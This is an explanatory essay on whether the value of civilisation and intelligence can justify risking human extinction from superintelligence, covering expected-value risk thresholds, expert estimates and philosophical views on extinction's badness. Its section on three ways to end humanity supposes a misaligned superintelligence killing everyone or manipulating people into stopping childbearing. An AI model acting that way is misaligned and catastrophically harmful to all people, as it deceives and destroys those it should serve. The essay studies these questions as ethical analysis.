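# Whether the value of civilisation and intelligence can justify accepting a risk of extinction from AI

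## What does it mean to justify a risk of extinction by the value of civilisation?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and many people who study it think it carries a real chance of killing everyone. Some of them think the risk is worth accepting because intelligence has done so much good and could do much more. Others also admire what humans have made, but conclude that nobody should gamble with it.

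This disagreement is more about ethics than forecasting. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at one in ten can still disagree about whether to accept the risk, because they value the possible gains and losses differently.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Human extinction is the permanent end of the human species, whether or not anything succeeds it. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of the value that the future could have held. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the related term "existential risk" in 2002. As *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recounts, he meant an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes outcomes in which humanity survives but loses most of the future it could have had.

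The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples of existential catastrophes that humanity survives. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. A nuclear war might leave survivors at bare subsistence, with no technological civilisation ever emerging again.

Extinction without existential catastrophe is harder to picture. Suppose that the last human dies two centuries from now, but the AIs humans built carry on. They are conscious and live well, they do science and make music, and in time they settle other planets. This is human extinction, yet the future may hold as much value as it would have held with humans in it, or more. Greaves accepts that such a replacement "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view", provided that the newcomers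 have the two properties that made humans special, intelligence and sentience (the capacity to feel). If the AIs were not sentient, their science and music would continue with nobody to enjoy them, and most of the value would be gone, unless, as Greaves adds, they went on to create large numbers of other beings who lived well.

Other writers make the same allowance when defining their terms. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, defines "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, describes a scenario in which natural selection turns humans into a wiser and kinder species over millions of years. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, but it would be odd to call that a disaster.

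How humanity ends still matters. If the AIs in the example had killed eight billion people to get where they are, those deaths would be terrible whatever came afterwards. The term "existential catastrophe" refers to the loss of the long future, so it may not cover a massacre that leaves that future intact.

### The prize, the stake and the continuation

People appeal to the value of civilisation and intelligence in three ways. One treats more intelligence as a prize worth a gamble:

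1. Human intelligence made nearly everything that people value beyond bare survival, from medicine to music.
2. Superintelligence would be far more intelligence, so it would make far more of what people value.
3. That gain is large enough to outweigh the chance that building it kills everyone.
4. So building it is worth the risk.

Premise 1 is fairly safe. Greaves credits human intelligence with the technologies behind the huge rises in population and living standards, and with the only remotely realistic prospect any species on Earth has of settling other worlds. In support of premise 2, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists cures for all diseases, therapies that return the old to youthful health, and help in avoiding wars. But the step from human intelligence to intelligence in general is weaker than it looks. Human intelligence has often served human ends, though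 it also produced nuclear weapons, and it did so because humans were the ones who had it. A superintelligence with other ends could be superb at achieving them and leave nothing that a human would value. So premise 2 holds only if the gamble succeeds, and the argument then depends on premise 3.

A second use of the same values treats civilisation as the stake:

1. The existing world, with its people and what they have built, is already very good, and its future may be better.
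2. Extinction would destroy all of it, with no second attempt.
3. Nobody should expose something so good and so irreplaceable to a substantial chance of destruction for the sake of an improvement.
4. So nobody should build superintelligence while the risk is substantial.

Premise 3 is open to challenge here, because people do risk irreplaceable things. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. The patient has only one life but may still be right to risk it, because the disease will otherwise be fatal. Whether the comparison is apt depends on how bad things would be for humanity without advanced AI, and on whether a safer way to develop it is likely to become available.

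The remaining argument concerns what would come after:

1. What is valuable in civilisation is its understanding and its experience, and the species that carries them is incidental.
2. AI could carry them on after humans.
3. So human extinction, with such AI to follow, would lose little of what matters.
4. So the chance of human extinction should weigh less in the decision than it seems to.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), said in *Can Humanity Survive AI* that the light of humanity "can go on without meat humans". The view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity is called successionism. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, replied that people who think this way are "playing dice with humanity's future", and he wants the law to forbid building self-interested AI that could overpower humans. People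 who care about humans as such will reject Premise 1, which is a claim about value. Premise 2 is a factual claim that nobody can yet check, because nobody knows whether AIs can be conscious, or whether the particular AIs that displaced humanity would be worth having.

### Expected value

Most writers on the subject use expected value to weigh a gain against a chance of loss. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

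Let the world without superintelligence be worth 100 units, and the world after a successful superintelligence 150. Extinction is worth 0. If building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of extinction, its expected value is 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 0 = 135. That is more than 100, so by this reckoning it is better to build. Building stays ahead until the chance of extinction reaches one in three, where the expected value falls to exactly 100. One in three is then the acceptable-risk threshold: the highest probability of extinction at which building still comes out better than the stated alternative, given these values. In general, with extinction at 0,

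acceptable-risk threshold = 1 − (value without superintelligence ÷ value after success).

Each of the three arguments is a claim about one of the numbers. Someone moved by the prize will say that 150 is far too low. If it is 1,000 instead, the threshold rises to 90%. Someone moved by the stake will say that the world is already close to as good as it could get. If its value is 140, the threshold drops below 7%. Someone who believes in the continuation will object to valuing human extinction at 0. If flourishing AIs would follow it, and that outcome is worth 60, the threshold rises from 33% to about 56%.

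The formula also shows why praise of civilisation cannot settle the matter alone. If civilisation is twice as valuable as anyone thought, and the improved civilisation is twice as valuable too, both numbers double and the threshold stays where it was. Only the ratio counts. (Philosophers also dispute whether expected value is the right guide at all when the loss would be total.)

### Whose good counts

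The units in the example must represent somebody's good. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be better because it contains more good, even if it isn't better for any particular person. The most common impersonal view is the total view, on which the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing.

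Suppose everyone alive today lives a long and happy life, but nobody has any more children, and nobody minds. On a person-affecting view, it is hard to find anything wrong with this, because it is worse for nobody. On the total view, it is an enormous loss, because all the good lives that could have followed would never be lived.

The expected benefit of reducing extinction risk can depend heavily on whether we count future people. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure counts only people now alive. On the total view, we would also add a thousandth of everyone who might ever live, which would make the eight million negligible by comparison.

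The impersonal view does not always favour caution, and the person-affecting view does not always favour speed. A longer future means that extinction would destroy more value, but also that superintelligence could add more, if it would help to fill that future with good lives. The views differ most clearly over delay. Deaths that occur while the world waits for a safer AI are a heavy loss if only existing people count, but a small one compared with a future of millions of years.

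### Now, later or never

So far the example has compared building with not building, but there are three options, which are to build now, build later, or never build. Never building also carries risk, because people would go on dying and other dangers would remain. The yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than the AI in question is usually called background risk. Bostrom, who argues that high risks can be worth taking for the sake of people now alive, estimates that 170,000 people ordinarily die each day, or about 62 million a year. In the example, the value of 100 for a world without superintelligence already includes the effect of background risk.

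Now suppose that if the world waited, safety research would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 4%, but deaths and forgone benefits during the wait would amount to a loss of 3 units.

| Option | Chance of extinction from AI | Value if all goes well | Cost of waiting | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | none | 100 | none | 100 |
| Now | 10% | 150 | none | 135 |
| Later | 4% | 150 | 3 | 141 |

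Building now is much better than never building, but worse than building later. If the alternative is never building, the whole benefit of AI is at stake. Building later gains nearly the same benefit, so the choice between now and later depends on whether the fall in risk outweighs what is lost by waiting. The acceptable-risk threshold therefore drops from 33% when the alternative is never building to 6% when it is building later, because only below 6% is building now worth more than 141, the value of building later.

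The drop in risk is worth 9 units in this example, so building now would be better if waiting lost 10 units of value, or if the years of waiting brought no progress on safety. The simple delay shown in the table may also not be available. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The case for haste has to rest on these points rather than on how valuable success would be.

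This matters because many arguments for building AI are arguments against never building it. Bostrom responds to the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that one could equally claim "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". That response has force against a permanent ban, but against a ten-year delay it shows only that some people who might have lived will die in those ten years. Few people defend a permanent ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, seem on Bostrom's reading to want superintelligence after a very long delay.

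### How large people say the risk is

A threshold of 33% or 6% is of little use without an estimate of the actual risk to compare it with. Many people have given estimates, and these vary widely.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell 2026) reports that Hubinger was talking about future systems without proper safeguards and considered the current risk low. His post followed the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*).

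In October 2026 Gowers, an outsider to the subject, urged readers to take the risk seriously but called himself "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular position on it. He said that in some circles it is not extreme to put the chance of extinction within five years at 30%.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collected other figures that September. Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, had said 10–20% the month before. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given 10–25%, and Elon Musk about 20%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another deep-learning pioneer, thinks such a disaster is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these estimates are for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Amodei's is for a "catastrophic outcome".

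The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates that a standing panel of AI experts gave in May and June 2026. They were asked how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of all people within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Such a catastrophe could fall well short of extinction, so the same experts' estimates for extinction should be lower.

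AI has advanced so far that older surveys are now of historical interest. Shendruk reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, specialists in existential risk gave the highest group median for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, at 4.75%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The share who put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question. The medians were 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. Although 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

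Some critics reject any attempt to estimate the probability that AI will cause extinction. Shendruk calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign", because it is not based on data and there are no past extinctions caused by AI from which to calculate a rate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case at length in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Hinton partly agrees. He told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

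## Why would human extinction be bad?

Almost everyone agrees that it would be terrible for an AI to kill eight billion people. They disagree about whether human extinction would be bad for any reason beyond those deaths. Some think it would be a further loss, perhaps a far bigger one, that nobody would ever be born again. Others think the deaths would account for all of the harm.

### Going extinct and being extinct

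In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres distinguished two meanings of "extinction". Going extinct is the process or event that ends humanity, and being extinct is the condition that follows. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. Some people dread a painful death but don't mind the thought of no longer existing, while others mind both.

Torres sorts views about extinction by what they imply about being extinct. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and deaths involved in going extinct. On a further-loss view, it is also bad because of what would be missing afterwards. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

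If a plague spread for a week until it had killed everyone, people with any of the three views could agree that things got worse as the death toll climbed, but they would disagree about the last death. An equivalence theorist would say it was about as bad as the one before it. A further-loss theorist would say it was far worse, because the whole human future was lost with it. A pro-extinctionist would say that things improved at that point, because no human would ever suffer again, though most pro-extinctionists would still regard the deaths as dreadful.

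The further-loss view is old. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's choice to be celibate, but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Nobody in his example suffers or dies early, so any crime must concern the people who will never live. Sidgwick was a utilitarian, who judged acts by the happiness they produce. One person's celibacy makes little difference to total happiness as long as other people have children, while universal celibacy brings human happiness to an end.

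### Three ways for a superintelligence to end humanity

Suppose someone builds a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, and that it has no experiences worth caring about. It might end humanity violently, with drones and engineered diseases, while food supplies and governments collapse. It might kill everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Or it might persuade everyone that having children is wrong, so that the last humans die of old age about 120 years later.

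| | Violent death | Instant, painless death | Voluntary end to childbearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Terrible, because of the suffering and the lives cut short | Terrible if death harms the person who dies; otherwise not bad | Not bad, unless the last generation suffers |
| Further-loss view | Terrible, and the lost future makes it worse still | Terrible, because the future goes as well as the people | Still a disaster, because the future goes all the same |
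| Pro-extinctionism | Dreadful to go through, though the empty world afterwards is better | Usually wrong, because it kills people against their will | Good, or at least better than carrying on |

Instant death is an awkward case for equivalence theorists. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us, because while we exist we are not dead, and once we are dead there is nobody left to harm. An equivalence theorist who agrees with him cannot object to the painless killing of everyone on Earth, but then cannot object to the painless murder of one person either, if nobody misses the victim. Most people think instead that death harms those who die by taking away the life they would have had, in which case instant extinction would harm eight billion people.

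In the voluntary case, the persuader is a superintelligence, which might be able to talk people into almost anything. If it tricked them out of having children they wanted, an equivalence theorist could object to what it did to them. The verdict "not bad" is right only if the AI's arguments were honest and people were free to reject them.

The last generation might also be miserable. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, points out that people in a disaster often comfort each other with the thought that it isn't the end of the world, which the last generation couldn't do. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that if people knew humanity was about to end, many would become despondent and lose interest in much of what gives their lives value. The last people to grow old would also have nobody younger to look after them. Even the philosopher David Benatar, the best-known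 pro-extinctionist, allows that it might be right to create some extra people to make the end more gradual.

Benatar accepts extinction only if people bring it about by choosing not to have children, and rejects any form of it that involves killing. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, an environmental group, holds the same view. One of the few exceptions is the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for the extermination of humanity for the sake of other species.

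In 2026 the philosopher Murilo Vilaça published a sharp reply to Torres's claims that bioethicists had neglected the subject and that philosophers had no robust framework for it. Vilaça searched Google Scholar for works from 2000 to 2024 that mention artificial superintelligence, ethics and a "theoretical framework", found 174, and complained that Torres had not reviewed them. The complaint is fair. A keyword search shows little about the quality of those works, but Torres made the sweeping claim and had to support it. Vilaça also objected, fairly, that Torres relied on a handful of texts to say what most pro-extinctionists believe, or most transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. Torres is therefore not a reliable source for how many people hold each view.

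The distinction between going extinct and being extinct still holds, since it doesn't depend on who else has written about it. Vilaça says it is unclear why these three positions should be the main ones. The reason is that being extinct could be worse than humanity carrying on, better, or neither, and each family of views gives one of those answers. Someone who thinks the answer depends on how the future would go can switch between them.

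Vilaça also complains that Torres asks readers to imagine a superintelligence without giving evidence about one. He and the philosopher Nicholas Agar have warned that such "charismatic" threats can distract people from other dangers. That is a good reason to ask how likely the scenario is before spending money on it, and Torres is in fact sceptical about it. But we can ask how bad something would be without knowing how likely it is.

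Vilaça has a stronger objection to a footnote in which Torres applies the term "digital eugenics" to a paper that Vilaça wrote with Andrea Lavazza. Vilaça says the paper considers making artificial successors only in a case where human extinction is already imminent and irreversible. If he is right, the label is unfair, though the classification doesn't depend on it.

### Parfit's two wars

The most famous argument for a further-loss view comes at the end of the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Peace is clearly the best outcome and the death of everyone the worst. Parfit expected most people to say that the gap between peace and the 99% war is larger than the gap between the two wars. He thought that the gap between the two wars was "very much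 greater".

If we count only deaths, most people are obviously right. With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 7.92 billion people, and killing everyone would add only 80 million more. But Parfit was thinking of what those 80 million could go on to do. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If we compare this possible history to a day, everything so far has taken a fraction of a second. The argument goes roughly like this:

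1. After a war that killed 99%, the survivors could rebuild, and humanity could still have nearly all of its future.
2. After a war that killed 100%, it would have none.
3. Losing that future would be far worse than the deaths of 99% of the people now alive.
4. So the gap between the two wars is greater than the gap between peace and the 99% war.

Premise 1 is a factual claim that might be false. If the survivors never got beyond bare subsistence, the 99% war would have destroyed most of the future, leaving much less for the 100% war to destroy. Premise 3 assumes that the future would be good on balance, which pro-extinctionists deny. It also assumes that the absence of a good future is a loss even when nobody is there to miss it, which equivalence theorists deny.

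Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would be concerned about the lost happiness. Others, who care little about the total amount of happiness, would be concerned about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, because the greatest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead.

In a paper published in 2017, after his death, Parfit calls person-affecting principles "deeply mistaken". These principles imply that there would be nothing wrong with everyone choosing to stop having children. But he grants that they are not obviously mistaken, because it is natural to doubt, as equivalence theorists do, that something could be bad if it was bad for nobody.

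### Whom would extinction wrong?

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns built a theory of the wrongness of extinction on that doubt in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She works within contractualism, a theory that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed. On this theory an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may reject a principle only because of what it means for individuals. That it would make the world contain less good is no ground for complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, quote her argument before attacking it. In outline:

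1. We wrong people only by failing to take their interests into account.
2. Someone who never exists has no interests and bears no burdens.
3. So we cannot wrong possible people by not creating them.

Finneron-Burns still thinks that human extinction would be wrong if it harmed existing people, for instance by killing them early. An AI that killed everyone, even painlessly, would give eight billion people grounds for complaint. Nobody would have grounds for complaint if everyone freely stopped having children and no one was worse off for it.

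The best objection in Beard and Kaczmarek's paper starts from lives that nobody should create. If a couple know that any child they conceive will live for a few years in constant agony, they would clearly wrong the child by conceiving it. So existence can be bad for someone, and this can count against creating them. But if existence can be bad for someone, presumably it can also be good for them. It can't be *better* for them than never existing, because nobody is ever in the condition of never existing. But it may still be good for them, in which case not creating them means failing to do something that would have been good for them. Beard and Kaczmarek take this idea from Parfit's last paper, and suggest that contractualists could treat such a missed benefit as grounds for complaint.

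Finneron-Burns could reply that the child in agony exists and can complain, whereas a happy child who was never conceived cannot. She could agree that existence is good for those who have it and still deny that withholding it wrongs anyone. So the objection shows that contractualists may count possible people, but not that they must. Beard and Kaczmarek more or less accept this, since they don't think their arguments could force Finneron-Burns to change her mind.

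She also has a practical worry. Nearly everything we do affects who will be born. If every possible person had a claim to be created, then for any principle, someone would have a reason to reject it, and we could never do anything right. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that claims to be created might be real but weaker than the claims of people who exist. That deals with the worry, but it also makes those claims harder to use as a reason for putting the long future ahead of people now alive.

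Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong people in the past who gave up their lives or livelihoods for future generations, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Botanists made such a sacrifice during the siege of Leningrad, for example, when they starved to death while guarding a collection of seeds they could have eaten.

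Finneron-Burns objected, in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), that it is unclear what counts as realising the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument assumes without support that existence is a benefit. The Leningrad case suggests that she is right on the first point. Crops bred from that collection have fed people for decades, so perhaps the botanists have already achieved what they died for. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard reply by restating their principle. They argue that if someone makes a great sacrifice, beyond what duty requires, and reasonably judges that it will let others achieve a greater good, we wrong that person by failing to promote that good. Perhaps we do, but this seems a weak claim against the wishes of living people who don't want children, and in the violent case the living have much stronger complaints of their own.

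### Would an empty world be better?

A view that ignores the happiness of future generations but counts their suffering can imply that extinction would be better than survival. Suppose that most people in the next century will be happy, but one in a hundred will have a life so miserable that it would be better not to live it. If only the miserable lives count, the next century will make the world worse, and it would be better for humanity to end now. Parfit thought a conclusion of this sort absurd. Beard and Kaczmarek use it as an objection to Johann Frick, another contractualist, who holds that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse.

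Benatar embraces a conclusion much like this one. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) he argues that pleasure and pain are asymmetrical:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists to miss it. Existing therefore brings both good and bad, while never existing is good in one respect and bad in none. He concludes that it is always better never to exist, however happy the life would have been, and that humanity should therefore stop having children.

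The best objection to Benatar's argument is that it judges missing pleasures and missing pains by different standards, and his conclusion doesn't follow if either standard is applied to both. If a missing pleasure is bad only when someone exists to miss it, then a missing pain should be good only when someone exists to be relieved, and never existing is neither good nor bad. If a missing pain can be good even when nobody exists, then a missing pleasure should be able to be bad when nobody exists, and a happy enough life would be better than never existing.

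Benatar replies that most of us believe it is wrong to have a child who will live in agony but not wrong to decline to have a happy one, and that we need the asymmetry to explain this. There are other explanations. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that for many people it has to do with the right of would-be parents to decide whether to have children. Someone can believe in that right and still think it would be a pity if nobody were ever happy again. The asymmetry also implies that a life of unbroken joy apart from one stubbed toe would be worse than never existing. Benatar accepts this sort of implication, but it is a good reason to doubt the asymmetry.

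Other pro-extinctionists argue from how bad the world actually is. Torres, who has some sympathy with them, lists pages of statistics, including about 440,000 murders in an average year and 735 million malnourished people. These figures show enormous suffering, but we would also need to know how much good there is, and most people seem glad to be alive. People could also put many of these evils right, and the hope of doing so is one of the main reasons for wanting superintelligence.

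### What people say when asked

Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put his question to the public. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Most people ranked no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last. The researchers then asked those people whether the gap was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. They counted anyone who chose the second gap as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

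In the main experiment, 1,251 British participants each read one of five versions of the question. The team repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and tried two versions on 196 Oxford students. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – |
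| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors go on to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

So Parfit was right about most people. The researchers think one reason is that people feel strongly for the victims. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose when the victims were zebras, or when people were sterilised rather than killed, although the rise for sterilisation was not statistically significant in the American sample. They also think people neglect the long-term consequences, because a reminder of these raised the British figure from 23% to 50%.

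"Neglect" may be too strong a word, because half of the British participants who read the reminder still thought that the first 80% of deaths made the bigger difference. They may have thought about the long future and given it less weight than several billion deaths. An equivalence theorist would find the large effect of the happy future harder to explain, since on that view what happens after extinction shouldn't matter. But the version with the happy future also told people that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the happiness.

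The researchers also asked 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who gave the usual ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even in the plain version. The sample is small, but the difference from the public is large. People who work on these risks shouldn't assume that everyone else sees the stakes as they do.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity went extinct in the next hundred years. In two American samples and a Chinese one, 66–70% said "bad" and 21–27% said "neither". The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to fulfil a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Participants thought a painful extinction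 would be worse than a painless one, but on average they thought even a painless one would be bad.

These answers seem closer to a further-loss view than the answers to Parfit's question do. But the two sets of results are compatible, because someone can think that the last death would end humanity's future and still think it worse to kill the first several billion people.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. These figures don't show how much risk the public would accept, because a person can think healthcare is more urgent than preventing extinction and still refuse to let a company take a 5% chance of killing everyone.

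### What the views imply about accepting a risk

Suppose one AI project is certain to kill 800 million people, while another has a 10% chance of killing everyone and is otherwise harmless. Both have an expected death toll of 800 million. An equivalence theorist who judges by expected deaths will think the two projects about equally bad. A further-loss theorist will think the second much worse, because it also carries a 10% chance of losing the future. How much worse depends on what that future would have been like.

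Even most pro-extinctionists don't welcome the risk of extinction from AI, because they think it wrong to kill people against their will. Without that prohibition, someone who believed that an empty world would be far better than this one, and that acts should be judged only by their results, would have to consider the violent death of everyone justified. This is a good reason to reject at least one of those two beliefs.

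On an equivalence view, the lost future does not count, but the risk of extinction is still serious because eight billion people would die. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the 62 million or so people who ordinarily die in a year. An equivalence theorist can weigh the deaths that AI might cause directly against the deaths it might prevent. If we count each death equally, then to offset the expected deaths, an AI with a 1% chance of killing everyone would have to save about 81 million lives when things went well.

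## Are civilisation and intelligence valuable in themselves?

On the further-loss view, extinction is bad partly because of what would be missing afterwards, most obviously happiness. But many philosophers doubt that the happiness people would have is a reason to create them, and most of these philosophers would still be appalled if humanity ended. Some of them think that civilisation, or the intelligence that made it, has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not as a means to something else.

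If civilisation is valuable in itself, that value could count for or against gambling on superintelligence. If superintelligence would leave the value of civilisation much as it is, building it would put that value at risk for little gain. But if superintelligence would greatly increase that value, this could be a reason to build it.

### Valuing humanity without wanting more of it

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that trying to keep humanity going is the right response to its final value. His argument is roughly this:

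1. Humanity has final value, because of its unique capacities for language, reason, morality, art and science.
2. Someone who responds rightly to a thing's final value will want it to survive, but need not want more things like it.
3. Humanity can survive only if people go on having children.
4. So there is a reason to make sure that people exist in the future, but not to make them as numerous as possible.

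Premise 2 is plausible for many things. People who value the Great Sphinx of Giza want it to last, but they don't want anyone to build more sphinxes.

The premise also bears on whether it matters how human lives are spread over time. Suppose that trillions of happy people could all live at once, after which humanity would die out, or that the same number could live one generation after another over millions of years. If the only reason to avoid extinction is to have more happy people, these histories are equally good. Frick thinks the longer one is better. Handfield, in *A good exit*, disagrees. He imagines a species with the population of New York that soon dies out, and another with the population of Swindon that lasts far longer, where each life in one is matched by an equally good life in the other. He sees no reason to prefer either. It is hard to have a firm intuition about this, but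 the question matters little here, because extinction by AI would prevent future lives rather than move them to an earlier date.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns raises a more serious worry in *‘Humanity’*. The Sphinx lasts because it is made of stone, but humanity lasts only if new people replace those who die. She points out that if only individual humans have final value, we could respect them all and still let humanity die out by not creating any more. So Frick needs humanity as a whole to have the value. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest. Someone who wants to preserve a forest needn't plant another one, but must keep replacing the trees. She adds that it is unclear how many trees make a forest. This is true, but the comparison helps Frick more than it hurts him, because he wants a reason to replace the trees that isn't a reason to cover the Earth with them. The vagueness doesn't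 matter for extinction, because eight billion people are clearly enough for humanity to exist and zero are not.

The Marxist political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a similar attitude, which he called conservative. Suppose someone offers to burn a good painting and replace it with a slightly better one. If we cared only about how much beauty the world contains, we should accept. Cohen thought we have some reason to refuse, because the painting we already have is valuable and the exchange would destroy it. As Handfield notes, this isn't a preference for things that last a long time, since it would apply even if the painting were a week old.

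These values can change how much risk is acceptable. In the earlier example, the world without superintelligence was worth 100, the world after a success was worth 150, and extinction was worth 0. Suppose those figures covered only welfare, and that humanity's existence is worth another 100 in itself. Humanity exists in both worlds where it survives, so we should add 100 to each, making them worth 200 and 250. The acceptable-risk threshold then drops from 33% to 20%, because the gamble puts more at risk without offering a larger gain. Doubling the value of both worlds instead would have left the threshold at 33%.

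### What has to survive?

Finneron-Burns uses several cases to test whether humanity survives as long as any humans do. In one, too few people are left to rebuild the population, and in another, everyone lives a wretched life. Both are like Greaves's existential catastrophes that humanity survives. In a further case, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, or people become so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence, and nobody makes art or scientific discoveries any more. *Homo sapiens* still exists in all of them, but most of what Frick values about humanity has gone.

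Preserving what people have made would not be enough either. Handfield imagines that a meteorite is about to kill everyone and vaporise every cultural artefact. In a variation, the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence survive for some years after the last human dies, but one person first gets a painful kick in the shins. Handfield finds it extremely hard to believe that the paintings' survival would be worth the kick. If he is right, art has little or no value when nobody will ever see it, and a reason to preserve civilisation has to be a reason to preserve people who can take part in it.

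Finneron-Burns concludes that "humanity" should mean human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. Including bodies is controversial because a conscious AI might also do science and enjoy music. She borrows an answer from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought something could matter to us even if it didn't matter from the point of view of the cosmos. We feel a kinship with other humans, and it may matter to us that humans do these things. This explains why humans might care whether humans or AIs do them, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to care.

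Her cases also show that a superintelligence could do what its makers wanted and still end much of what Frick values. If people let it do all their thinking until they could no longer think for themselves, humanity's final value might disappear without anyone dying.

### Unfinished business

In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett denied that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them. He still thought "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because it had been an exciting story and some of its long-term endeavours were incomplete. Bennett put this down to personal preference. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to turn it into a reason that other people could share:

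1. Humanity has begun some projects that have a goal, such as the scientific attempt to understand nature.
2. It would be valuable to reach these goals or get closer to them, and not only because people would be better off.
3. Extinction would stop these projects.
4. So extinction would be bad for a reason other than lost welfare.

Knutzen distinguishes progress-value, the value of getting closer to completing something worthwhile, from perpetuation-value, the value of carrying on. It makes sense to want people to go on making art, but nobody could finish it. Science does have a goal, even if humans never reach it. Knutzen doesn't think that the goal of a just world gives us a reason to make sure that there are people in the future, because people's hunger is only a reason to feed them. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to make sure that humanity continues.

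People who think that only welfare matters will reject premise 2. Knutzen asks them to suppose that physicists find a single theory of all the forces of nature, but nobody is better off for it. He thinks the discovery would still be meaningful. He also considers a good objection. If people formed a long chain of lights that made a beautiful pattern from space, but nobody ever saw it and the people in the chain got nothing out of it, this would be pointless. Why, then, isn't scientific progress pointless when it makes nobody better off?

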